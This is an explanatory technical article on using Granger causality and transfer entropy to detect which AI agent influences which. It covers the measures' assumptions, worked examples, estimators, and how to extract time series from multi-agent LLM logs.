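# Testing which AI agent influences which: Granger causality, transfer entropy and the effect of feedback

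## What it means for one agent to drive another

Granger causality and transfer entropy are two statistical measures of directed influence between time series, which are records of a quantity at successive moments. Granger causality comes from econometrics, and *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) gave it a testable form. Transfer entropy comes from information theory. Economists, neuroscientists and ecologists use such measures on systems they can watch but not easily experiment on, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that act repeatedly and respond to what other programs do. The agent that may be influencing another is the *source*, and the other agent is the *target*. Both measures detect influence when adding the source's past to the target's *own history*, meaning its recorded past, improves the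 prediction of what the target does next.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They also had each model debate a copy of itself, to see where its conversations ended up without a different model's influence. In the mixed debates, the models became more like their partners, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models to adopt its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

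A repeated game leaves a record of each player's moves but no text in which one player visibly answers the other, so any influence has to show up in the pattern of the moves. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) studied reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their choices according to the rewards they receive. The learners played a coordination race and a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do so.

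One reason to find the direction of influence is to repair failures. In a team of language-model agents, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's premise, and the failure may appear many steps later. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for what they call the decisive error, the earliest pair of agent and step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A failed run can also contain mistakes that another agent later corrected, which look suspicious in the log even though they did no harm.

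Other analysts want to identify which agent leads. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapted transfer entropy to conversation and tried it on 300 dialogues in which one person asked another for a charitable donation. One would expect the persuader to lead in such dialogues. Auditors of coordination have a harder problem, because when two pricing agents raise their prices together, each may be reacting to the other, or both may be reading the same cost data. A regulator would presumably care a great deal about the difference, but a chart of the two prices could look the same in both cases.

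### Three meanings of "X causes Y"

The claim that one agent drives another may have any of three meanings. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, calls them predictive causality, coupled dynamics and structural causality.

Predictive causality means that X helps to predict Y, which does not guarantee that changing X will change Y. Econlib's short biography *Clive W. J. Granger* notes that even if the money supply Granger-causes national output, the Federal Reserve may not be able to use it to steer the economy. Likewise, an analyst may find that agent A's messages help to predict agent B's, but that editing A's messages doesn't change B's.

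X and Y have coupled dynamics when they belong to one dynamical system, a set of rules that produces the next state from the present state of all the parts. Predator and prey are the standard example, since the number of each enters the rule for the other. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) defines causation this way, and one of its simulations shows why plain correlation is a poor guide to it. Two simulated species affect each other at every step, but their numbers rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, then seem unrelated. Over 1,000 steps their correlation is 0.0054, which is close to zero.

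Structural causality means that changing X would change Y. In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou (2022) say that X causes Y if some outside perturbation of X can change Y. Not every perturbation has to have an effect. More persuasion will not move an agent that is already fully persuaded, but the persuader was still a cause. Nobody has to carry out the change either, since Butler and colleagues require only that it be possible in principle. With AI agents, an engineer can often carry it out by replacing or blocking a message and running the system again. This is an *intervention*, and the decisive error of Liao and colleagues is an entirely interventional concept. Ko and Geiping's comparison is also close to an intervention, because they changed a model's partner and observed the difference.

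Granger causality and transfer entropy measure only predictive causality. Papadopoulos and Psannis object that people routinely describe transfer entropy as measuring "causality", although shared influences can produce transfer entropy too. Suppose two agents read the same news feed and one reacts a step sooner. The quick agent's messages will then predict the slow agent's messages, but silencing the quick agent would not change what the slow agent writes. The feed is a *common driver*, an influence acting on both agents.

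More data of the same kind may not solve this problem. Butler and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can generate identical probability distributions, and both tests rely only on those distributions. Predictive causality does imply structural causality under certain further assumptions. But an engineer who wants to know which agent to fix is asking the interventional question, which a predictive result can answer only as far as those assumptions hold.

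### Granger's two ideas

Granger's definition rests on the order of events and on where information can be found. A cause comes before its effect. Earlier econometricians had mostly looked for causes within systems of simultaneous equations, and Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in their memoir *Clive Granger*, credit him with putting the "arrow of time" at the centre instead. He took the suggestion from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Precedence alone is not enough to show causation, since weather forecasts precede the weather without causing it.

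So Granger also required the cause to hold information about the effect that is available nowhere else. In his definition, an analyst predicts the target from all the information in the universe, then predicts it again from everything except the source's series. If the prediction gets worse, the source was a cause. Granger called the use of all the information in the universe "completely unreal" and settled for a specified set of recorded series. Every result is therefore relative to that set, and Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding variables can reverse a conclusion about what Granger-causes what.

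Sugihara and colleagues call this requirement *separability*. For two agents, it means that the source must carry information relevant to the target's next step that the target's own history does not already contain. Feedback, where each agent influences the other, can undermine separability because the source's behaviour is partly a response to the target's earlier behaviour, so the target's history may already contain what the source would have added. In a simple example from Yuan and Shou, two variables each copy the other's previous value. Each series therefore repeats its own value from two steps back, and the other variable's history does not improve the prediction, even though changing either variable would change the other.

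### Uncertainty in bits

Granger measured how much a source helps by the size of the prediction error. Transfer entropy measures it by how much uncertainty the source's past removes. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth) proved that the two measures are equivalent when the variables follow a bell curve.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

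H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

For a fair coin, heads and tails each carry log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits because it is expected, while tails carries 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, less than half the entropy of the fair coin. The same measure applies beyond coins. Goodall and colleagues recall that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used English as his first example and measured in bits how predictable each successive letter is.

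*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. Suppose a source agent tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate or defect, and a target agent repeats the source's previous move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. An observer who has not seen the source's moves has 1 bit of uncertainty about the target's next move, because both moves are equally likely. Seeing the source's last move reduces this uncertainty to 0.47 bits, which is the conditional entropy. The reduction of 0.53 bits is the *mutual information* between the source's last move and the target's next one.

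Mutual information has no direction. In the coin game, an observer who sees either the source's move or the target's later move learns 0.53 bits about the other. Transfer entropy has a direction because it is the mutual information between the source's past and the target's next value, given the target's own past. The source makes a fresh toss each round in the coin game, so the target's past moves give no information about the next toss, and taking them into account makes no difference. The transfer entropy from source to target is therefore also 0.53 bits.

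If the source instead alternates between cooperating and defecting after a random first move, and the target copies as before, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. But anyone can infer the alternation from a long enough record of the target's moves, and the source's record then adds almost nothing to a prediction of the target's next move. Transfer entropy conditioned on that long history therefore drops almost to zero. The source's influence in the interventional sense is unchanged, because if an engineer changed one of the source's moves, the target would still copy the new move nine times in ten.

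### What kind of series the agents produce

The fair coin supplied innovations, which the alternating rule did not. An *innovation* is the part of a series' next value that the recorded past does not determine. Reinforcement learners produce innovations when they try moves at random, and language models usually produce them because they draw each next word from a probability distribution. A fact that an agent has just looked up is also an innovation relative to the other agent's log. Innovations differ from measurement errors. Yuan and Shou stress that noise within the process carries forward and affects later values, while a recording error affects only the record.

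A series is *stationary* when its probability distribution, including its average and spread, stays constant over time. Granger restricted his definitions to stationary series. Udny Yule explained in 1926 that series which drift often appear related when they are not. This accounted for correlations that had puzzled early statisticians, such as the one between murders in the United Kingdom and membership of the Church of England. Learning agents tend to drift because of how they are trained. Many begin by choosing at random and do so less as training goes on, so their first thousand moves and their last thousand come from different distributions.

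Butler and colleagues distinguish this from *causal stationarity*, which means that the rule generating the series stays fixed. A random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, always follows the same rule, but its spread grows without limit. Similarly, a learner can keep the same update rule while its moves change greatly.

*Feedback* occurs when the source also reacts to the target's moves, which it did not do in the coin game. In Granger's terms, X causes Y and Y causes X. An agent's action then affects the agent itself, a round or more later, through its partner's reply. Almost any conversation involves feedback, as does play between two learners who can observe each other's moves.

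A system is *deterministic* when its present state fixes its next state exactly, so there are no innovations. A language model that always picks its most probable next word comes close to this. Granger said his theory was not relevant for such series, and gave an example in which two quantities simply grow with time. Let X run 2, 4, 6, 8 and let Y run 6, 9, 12, 15. Adding 2 to the last X predicts the next X perfectly, and so does taking two thirds of the last Y. Granger therefore saw no way to decide whether Y was a cause of X.

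A deterministic system can be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially, at an average rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the gap between two nearly identical starting points doubles at each step (an exponent of about 0.69), a difference of one part in a million grows to fill the whole range after about twenty steps. The two simulated species of Sugihara and colleagues behave chaotically, which is how their populations can be linked at every step yet uncorrelated over a thousand steps. A chaotic series contains no innovation if it is recorded exactly, but rounding the record to three decimals introduces some, because the discarded digits soon determine where the series goes.

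## Computing the Granger test and transfer entropy

Both tests compare a prediction of the target series Y from its own history with one that also uses the history of the source series X. The calculations below assume that both series are stationary.

### The linear Granger test

The standard test uses linear regression, which predicts Y as a weighted sum of past values. Butler and colleagues describe the procedure. The analyst chooses a history length Q, the number of past steps the prediction may use, and then fits a *restricted model* containing only the target's own history:

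Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + error

Next comes a *full model*, which adds the source's last Q values:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_Q X(t−Q) + error

The analyst fits the weights separately in each model by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The remaining errors are the *residuals*. If the source's past does not help predict the target, the true b weights are all zero and the two models have the same residual variance. In a finite record, the full model will still fit slightly better because its extra weights fit some of the noise. The analyst must therefore test whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce.

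An F-test divides the improvement per added weight by the error that remains:

F-statistic = [(S_restricted − S_full) / q] / [S_full / (n − m)]

Here S is a model's sum of squared residuals, q is the number of added weights, n is the number of observations and m is the number of weights in the full model, including any constant. A likelihood-ratio test uses n × ln(S_restricted / S_full) instead. If there is no influence and the record is long, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, so the analyst can look up how often a larger value would occur by chance.

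Neither statistic measures how strong the influence is, because both grow as the record gets longer. For strength, analysts use a measure that the econometrician John Geweke introduced in 1982:

F = ln(restricted residual variance / full residual variance)

This F, which is different from the F-statistic, is zero when the source does not help predict the target. To test for influence in the other direction, the analyst swaps X and Y and fits both models again.

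### A one-way example with numbers

Let X be white noise with variance 1, meaning that each value is a random draw independent of the earlier ones. Let Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. X contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of Y, which is therefore 1.25. Past values of Y depend on older draws of X, which don't help predict X(t−1), so the restricted model has a residual variance of 1.25. The full model includes X(t−1), so its residual is only the noise, with variance 1. Therefore F = ln 1.25 = 0.223 from X to Y. From Y to X, F is zero because past values of Y don't help predict X.

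Suppose an analyst has 100 observations, uses one past step and gets these variances. The sums of squares are 125 and 100, and the full model has three weights (a constant and one for each agent's last value). The F-statistic is 25 / (100/97) = 24.3, far above 3.94, the value it would exceed by chance 5% of the time. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 100 × 0.223 = 22.3, also far above its 5% threshold of 3.84.

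The record could be as short as about 35 observations. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) shows that when the influence is real, the likelihood-ratio statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution shifted upwards by an amount that depends on n × F. With one added weight, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level requires n × F to be 7.85, and 7.85 / 0.223 is about 35. This figure is rough, since the approximation improves only slowly as the record grows.

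Detecting a weak influence requires a much longer record. If the weight on X is 0.2 instead of 0.5, F is 0.039 and the analyst needs about 200 observations. If the weight is 0.1, the analyst needs nearly 800. Including unnecessary past values also increases the number of observations needed. The original example needs about 58 if the full model includes five past values of X instead of one, because four of the five added weights only fit noise.

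### Why F is not the size of the effect

Most agents don't behave like white noise, because what they do in one round resembles what they did in the last. Suppose X now keeps 90% of its previous value, so that X(t) = 0.9 X(t−1) + noise, while the rule for Y stays the same. Raising X by one unit still raises the next Y by half a unit. But Y's past now contains information about X's current level, which the restricted model can use to predict Y.

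The variance of Y is 2.32 with no history in the model. Including one past value of Y in the restricted model reduces the residual variance to 1.71, and including Y's entire past reduces it to 1.53. The full model's residual variance is 1 in both cases. F is therefore 0.54 with one past value and 0.43 with the entire past, although the effect of X on Y is the same.

*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss in linear systems with one step of history. The proportional increase in error that Granger's test assigns to the source is smaller than the response that the source's ordinary fluctuations produce, by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between source and target. In the persistent example, the response is 1.32 and ρ² is 0.46, so the increase is 1.32 × (1 − 0.46)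 = 0.71, from 1 to 1.71. In brain scans of ten resting people, the Granger measure was 39.4% below the response. An analyst who ranks agents by F may therefore place a strong influence below a weaker one because the strongly influenced target resembles its source.

The example also shows a problem with using the same history length in both models. Here the full model needs only one step, but the best restricted model needs infinitely many. Using one step in both overstates F, giving 0.54 instead of 0.43. Adding steps to both reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. To avoid this, Gutknecht and Barnett (2019), in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators*, studied fitting only the full model and calculating the ideal restricted model's error from the full model's weights. When there is no influence, this estimate does not follow an ordinary chi-square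 distribution, so they derived the distribution it does follow. The problem mostly affects estimates of how strong an influence is. When there is no influence, the restricted model needs no more steps of the target's history than the full one, and the ordinary test remains valid in long records.

### Transfer entropy from a table of counts

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy because time-delayed mutual information picks up history that two systems merely share. In one simulation, a chain of coupled units settled into a repeating two-step cycle. No new information was passing between neighbours, and the transfer entropy was zero, but the mutual information was 1 bit.

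Write y′ for the target's next value, y for its last k values and x for the source's last l values. Then:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

The sum runs over every combination of the three. It is the mutual information between x and y′ given y, which equals the difference in conditional entropies H(y′ | y) − H(y′ | y, x). For agents with a few possible moves, the simplest way to calculate it is the *plug-in* estimate, which treats the observed frequency of each combination as its probability.

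Take the coin game again, but let Y copy X's last move with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. With one step of history for each agent, 1,000 rounds would on average give these counts:

| Y's last move | X's last move | Y cooperates next | Y defects next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 200 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 50 | 200 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 200 | 50 |
| Defect | Defect | 50 | 200 |

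To predict Y from its own history alone, we ignore X's column and add the rows that have the same previous move by Y. After Y cooperates, it cooperates 250 times and defects 250 times, and the same holds after it defects, so the uncertainty about its next move is 1 bit. To predict Y from both histories, we keep the rows separate. In each row one move has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

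For the reverse direction, the analyst makes a new table with X's next move in the last two columns. Since X is tossing a fair coin, the expected count in each of the eight cells is 125. The uncertainty about X's next move is 1 bit with or without Y's history, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is zero.

Barnett and Bossomaier proved that the plug-in estimate is a likelihood-ratio statistic. When there is no influence, the estimate in *nats* (the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits), multiplied by 2n, follows a chi-square distribution in long records. A test based on this distribution needs only about 25 rounds of the copying example for an 80% chance of detection. Many analysts instead compare the estimate with surrogates, which are artificial series built to have no link to the target.

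### Where the two measures agree

Barnett and colleagues proved that, for jointly Gaussian series, transfer entropy in nats is exactly F/2. "Jointly Gaussian" means that any set of values from the series follows a multivariate bell curve. The proof uses the entropy of a bell curve with variance v, which is ½ ln(2πe v). Transfer entropy is the restricted model's entropy minus the full model's. The constants cancel, leaving half the log of the variance ratio, which is F/2. In the white-noise example, transfer entropy is therefore 0.223 / 2 = 0.112 nats, or 0.161 bits.

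Moves in a game are not Gaussian, so the formula can give the wrong transfer entropy. In the copying example, with cooperation coded as 1 and defection as 0, knowing X's last move reduces the variance of Y's next move from 0.25 to 0.16 in the linear test. The formula takes half the base-2 log of 0.25/0.16, which is 0.32 bits, but the correct transfer entropy is 0.278 bits.

The linear test can also miss an influence completely. Suppose Y cooperates exactly when X's last two moves were the same, and X again tosses a fair coin. Neither of X's moves alone helps predict Y's move, so both get a weight of zero in the regression and F is zero. Together they determine Y's move, and the transfer entropy with two steps of source history is 1 bit, the largest value possible when Y has two moves to choose from.

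Replacing the linear regressions with a more flexible model can help when the data are not Gaussian. For Gaussian data it gains nothing, since *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) notes that the two linear regressions already capture the whole entropy difference. A flexible model also fits noise easily, so Ancona, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, in *Extending Granger causality to nonlinear systems*, set a condition that any nonlinear version should meet. If the source's past is statistically independent of the target and its history, adding it must not reduce the prediction error once the record is long enough. They point out that one earlier method, which fitted separate linear models to small neighbourhoods of the data, needed very long records to meet this condition.

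The equivalence also concerns the true values of the two measures, which an analyst can only estimate. The estimates will match if the analyst assumes Gaussian data and calculates both from the same variances. They may differ, even on Gaussian data, if the analyst estimates transfer entropy by counting or by another method.

### Choosing the histories and the lag

Transfer entropy can indicate influence where there is none if the calculation includes too little of the target's history. Suppose Y repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect regardless of what other agents do, and X runs through the same cycle one step behind, ignoring Y. With one step of history, Y's last move leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next move, because each move is followed equally often by itself and by the other. Adding X's last move shows where Y is in the cycle, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.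 With two steps of history, Y's own moves already show where it is in the cycle, so the transfer entropy is zero. For this reason, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends letting the target's history grow without limit in principle, while accepting that any real calculation must use a finite history.

The test can only detect influence from the steps included in the source's history. Schreiber suggested using either one step or as many steps as for the target, and noted that people usually prefer one because it requires less computation. In the example where Y responds to whether X's last two moves match, using only one step of X's history would give a transfer entropy of zero.

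*Lag* is the delay between the source's action and the target's response. If an agent answers messages three rounds late, a test at lag 1 may not detect the influence. Butler and colleagues say the window should ideally match the longest delay in the system, but that analysts rarely know this delay beforehand. Analysts often try several window lengths and choose the one with the best score on the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, both of which reward fit and penalise extra parameters. Some software selects individual lags, so the analyst can test for a response after ten rounds without including lags 1 to 9.

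No choice of lag can recover the order of events if the log is too coarse to show it. For example, if two pricing agents respond to each other within minutes but the log holds one price per day, cause and effect fall in the same row. Butler and colleagues warn that recording too coarsely can make a delayed influence look simultaneous, and that a method may then get the direction of influence wrong.

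*Directed information* avoids choosing a window by using everything that has happened so far. In the version due to the information theorist James Massey, it is a sum over all n rounds:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…X_t ; Y_t | Y₁…Y_{t−1})

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses this measure for language models because each word they produce can depend on all the text before it. Transfer entropy is roughly the same measure with the histories cut to a fixed window, calculated for one round instead of summed over all of them. Unlike transfer entropy, Massey's sum includes the source's move in the current round, X_t, which an analyst should drop if the agents move simultaneously and neither can see the other's move. In the copying example, each round after the first contributes 0.278 bits, so 100 rounds contain about 27.5 bits of directed information.

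Directed information is harder to estimate from a single log because a complete history never occurs twice. Analysts usually have to assume that the process's memory fades or ends after some number of steps. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) studies plug-in estimates for processes whose memory has no fixed limit, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how far transfer entropy estimates deviate in finite records. Language-model agents that reread the whole conversation before each turn seem closer to this case than to a game-player that remembers one move.

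### How quickly the counts run out

If both agents have a possible moves, and the analyst uses k steps of history for each, the table has a^(2k+1) cells. The number multiplies by a² with every step added. The last column below shows the average plug-in estimate for agents with two moves that do not influence each other at all:

| Steps of history for each agent | Cells with two moves | Cells with four moves | Average estimate in 1,000 rounds without influence |
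|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 0.001 bits |
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.009 bits |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 0.04 bits |
| 4 | 512 | 262,144 | 0.17 bits |

The averages in the last column are approximate. Each is the degrees of freedom that Barnett and Bossomaier give for the plug-in estimate, (a−1)a^k(a^k−1), divided by 2n, in nats. In the last row, where the average cell holds only two rounds, the true bias is somewhat larger.

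The bias arises because small samples make outcomes look more predictable than they are. For example, four tosses of a fair coin are more likely to split unevenly than to give two heads and two tails. Including the source's history divides the same rounds into smaller groups, so the target looks more predictable than it does from its own history alone. This raises the estimate even if the source has no influence. With 100 rounds and three steps of history, the bias is about 0.4 bits, which is larger than the true transfer entropy in the copying example.

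Papadopoulos and Psannis used the plug-in estimate for their two-move learners, with the standard Miller–Madow correction. This adds (occupied cells − 1) / 2n nats to each entropy in the calculation, which removes part of the bias. Even with one step of history and 12,000 rounds per run, they could not reliably detect influences weaker than about 0.00036 bits.

Few conversations are nearly that long. Ko and Geiping's debates lasted 20 turns. If an analyst gave each turn one of two labels and used one step of history, they would have at most 19 transitions to spread over eight cells. Pooling conversations between the same two agents gives larger counts, but this works only if the agents behave alike in all of them. Otherwise the analyst has to use either a short history, which risks finding false influence as in the four-step cycle, or a method that doesn't rely on counts.

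### Estimators for continuous values and text

Prices, response times and other continuous quantities rarely take the same value twice, so the analyst has to group similar values before counting them. The simple approach is to sort them into bins, but Barnett and Bossomaier warn that this is likely to be very inefficient and that finer bins don't necessarily bring the estimate steadily closer to the true value. Schreiber instead counted how many past situations lay within a chosen distance of the present one. For the breathing and heart rate of a sleeping patient, this method gave higher estimates of transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of distances. At very small distances, both estimates fell towards zero because too few situations were close enough to count.

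Nearest-neighbour estimators use a distance that adapts to the data. They treat each observation as a point, find its few closest neighbours and infer the local probability density from how far away those are. The most popular is the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator, which chooses its neighbourhoods so that some of the errors cancel. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024) explains that the search space has one dimension for the target's next value, plus one for every past value of either agent. One step of history from each agent therefore requires three dimensions, and five steps require eleven. Papadopoulos and Psannis give a rule-of-thumb limit of about 20 dimensions, but say that the limit is often nearer 10 in applied work. Ten dimensions allow about four steps of history from each agent.

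Neural networks can handle more dimensions, but their estimates need more careful interpretation. Several of these estimators train a network to maximize a lower bound on the information. If training goes badly, the bound stays low, so a small value may reflect a poorly trained network rather than a weak influence. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical argument that estimators of this kind can need exponentially large datasets. Its method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to learn probability distributions with and without the conditioning history, then measures how far apart they are. *TREET* (2024) uses transformers, the architecture of language models, partly because earlier neural estimators had trouble with long histories.

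None of these methods seems necessary for agents with only a few moves. Papadopoulos and Psannis chose plain counts so they could test their data preparation without also having to doubt the estimator.

Counting does not work for text, because almost no message occurs twice. Goodall and colleagues instead use a language model as the estimator, since such models already assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. They score each of the target's messages twice, once with only the target's own earlier messages as context and once with the source's messages added. The average gain in log-probability is the transfer entropy. The result depends on the model used for scoring. If the model makes poor use of the target's own earlier messages, the result will wrongly attribute to the source information that the target's history already contained.

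## Turning agents' messages and actions into series

A team of language-model agents leaves a log of messages, tool calls and results, but neither test can run on it directly. The analyst must first decide which quantity to extract, what counts as one time step, and which agents could have reached which others. A poor decision can create an apparent influence or hide a real one.

### What to record

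The easiest variable to use is an action with a clear value. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a task by Riedl in which ten agents each propose an integer, and the sum has to match a hidden number. The agents cannot see one another's proposals and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Their proposals already form series, but one agent can influence another only through the group's feedback, because they exchange no messages.

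When agents argue, the analyst can record each agent's stance, its position for or against a statement. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), every agent declares a stance label, a confidence and its reasoning in each round. Such series are usually short. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) had five agents post once in each of five rounds, which gives four transitions per agent. A stance also leaves out most of what an agent wrote, so it would miss things like the conversational habits that spread between models in Ko and Geiping's debates.

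If a language model assigns the stance scores, it should read each message alone. A model that reads the whole conversation may use what the source just wrote to interpret a vague reply from the target, which would put the source's information into the target's series.

A coarse variable can also need a longer history. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, each prompt contains the previous reasoning of the agent and its neighbours, so the texts of one round depend on the past only through the texts of the round before. The stance labels may need more than one round of history, because two agents with the same label may have reasoned with very different conviction, and their earlier labels may help to tell them apart.

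How open to influence the agents appear depends on which of their own past opinions the model includes. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted a model to the stances of five agents, in which each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of all five agents' current opinions. The agents gave their own current opinion a weight of about one third. When the model also allowed for attachment to their initial opinions, that weight fell to about one fifth.

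An *embedding* keeps more of a message's content. It is a list of numbers, often hundreds, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Nearest-neighbour estimators can't handle that many dimensions well, so researchers usually reduce the text to something smaller. According to Goodall and colleagues, Ver Steeg and Galstyan measured influence between Twitter users from the topics of their posts, and Kiddle and colleagues used toxicity scores. A test on toxicity scores can only show whether one user's toxicity predicts another's.

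### What counts as one step

When agents take turns, putting each round in one row can hide the first speaker's influence from a lag-1 test. Suppose X speaks first in every round and Y replies. X's message and Y's reply then share a row, so the test compares Y's reply with X's message from the previous round instead of the one Y was answering. If the agents in the copying example took turns this way, the test would give zero instead of 0.278 bits. Lag 1 is correct for Y's influence on X, because X's next message comes one row after Y's reply. If each agent influences the other, the analyst may therefore detect only Y's influence and conclude that Y leads.

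To avoid this, the analyst can count time in the target's messages and pair each one with the source's most recent message before it.

The order of speakers may depend on the conversation. Microsoft's *Group Chat* documents a framework in which an orchestrator picks the next speaker, either in a fixed rotation or based on what the agents have written. When the choice depends on what they have written, a source may influence whether the target speaks at all, which a series of message contents won't show. Turns in which the target was silent are best left as gaps, because filling them with its last value makes the target look more predictable from its own history than it is.

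Some systems run agents in parallel. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* describes *supersteps*, in which the framework delivers all pending messages, runs every agent that received one, and waits for all of them to finish before delivering anything new. Agents in the same superstep cannot have read one another's output, so the superstep is the natural time step and lag 1 is the shortest possible delay. If a fast agent finishes ten seconds before a slow one in the same superstep, sorting the log by clock time would make it look as if the slow agent could have read the fast agent's message.

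### From one broadcast to several directed events

Both tests apply to one source and one target at a time, but agents often address a whole group. In Microsoft's group chat, the orchestrator sends each reply to all the other agents. With five agents, one message becomes four directed events, one for each recipient. A round in which each agent speaks once produces 20 directed events from only five messages, so the events are not 20 independent observations.

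Each of these events records only that a message reached an agent. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this visible exposure from realized influence, which is how much a source changes another agent's beliefs. One way to measure realized influence is to block a message and run the team again. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "Granger-style" attribution, although it is an intervention rather than a test on a log.

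Routing rules can at least exclude pairs of agents that cannot influence each other, provided the analyst knows every channel, including shared files. Two agents that never exchange messages may still use the same file, and the agent that wrote it can influence the other long afterwards. In that case, the useful time to record is when the second agent read the file.

### When the target's context already contains the source

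For a language-model agent, "the target's past" could mean the messages it has written or its *context*, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The context normally includes the source's messages. If the analyst conditions on the whole context, those messages add no further information, and the measured influence is zero however strong the real influence is.

In a three-turn example, the target, Y, first asks which of two databases the team should use. In the second turn, the source, X, tosses a fair coin and names one. In the third, Y adopts X's choice with probability 0.95 and otherwise picks the other database.

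Y's own output before the third turn is just the question, which gives no information about the coin toss, so the uncertainty about Y's choice is 1 bit. Seeing X's answer reduces it to 0.286 bits. Y's context, by contrast, contains both the question and X's answer, so the uncertainty given the context is already 0.286 bits, and supplying X's answer again changes nothing. With subscripts for the turns:

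Conditioning on Y's outputs: H(Y₃ | Y₁) − H(Y₃ | Y₁, X₂) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits

Conditioning on Y's context: H(Y₃ | Y₁, X₂) − H(Y₃ | Y₁, X₂) = 0 bits

The context has this effect because the source acts through it. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) describes the coupling between its language-model agents as stateless, meaning that only the current prompt drives it. If an agent carries nothing else from one turn to the next, all influence from other agents must pass through the text that such an analyst has conditioned on.

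The mistake is easy to make because of how frameworks store their data. Microsoft's group chat gives each agent a separate session but keeps every session synchronized with the full conversation, so each agent's stored history contains everyone's messages. An embedding of the agent's whole prompt has the same problem, as does a running summary of the conversation, even if the target wrote it. When a reply quotes the message it answers, the analyst should remove the quotation before using the reply as the target's history.

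Conditioning on outputs alone leaves some of the later effects of a source's message uncounted. Suppose Y repeats its database choice in nine further messages. Y's third-turn message already predicts all nine, so X adds information only once, and the average over the ten messages is 0.07 bits. A message that settled the whole project can therefore score lower than small talk that the target echoes in every turn.

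### Semantic transfer entropy

The language-model estimate of Goodall and colleagues, which they call *semantic transfer entropy*, avoids the trap because it leaves the source's messages out of one of its two predictions. Let Y be the target's next message, Y⁻ the target's earlier messages, X⁻ the source's earlier messages and Z⁻ those of everyone else:

STE(X→Y) = average of [ log₂ p(Y | Y⁻, X⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(Y | Y⁻, Z⁻) ]

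Given the conversation, the model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) of Y. The first term is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. The second term is computed the same way, except that a mask blocks *attention* from Y to the source's recent messages. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Dividing the difference between the two terms by the number of tokens in Y gives bits per token. The accompanying software, PSIDyn (*Python Semantic Information Dynamics*), needs only the author, order and text of each message, and the number of past turns to consider.

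Goodall and colleagues mask the source's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would shift the position of every later message and change how the model represents it. But the mask blocks only the direct route from the source's messages to the prediction. The target's earlier replies remain visible, and the model processed them with the source's messages in view. Some information from the source's older messages can therefore still reach the prediction, which would make the measured influence too small. This cannot happen with the source's latest message if no other message comes between it and the target's reply.

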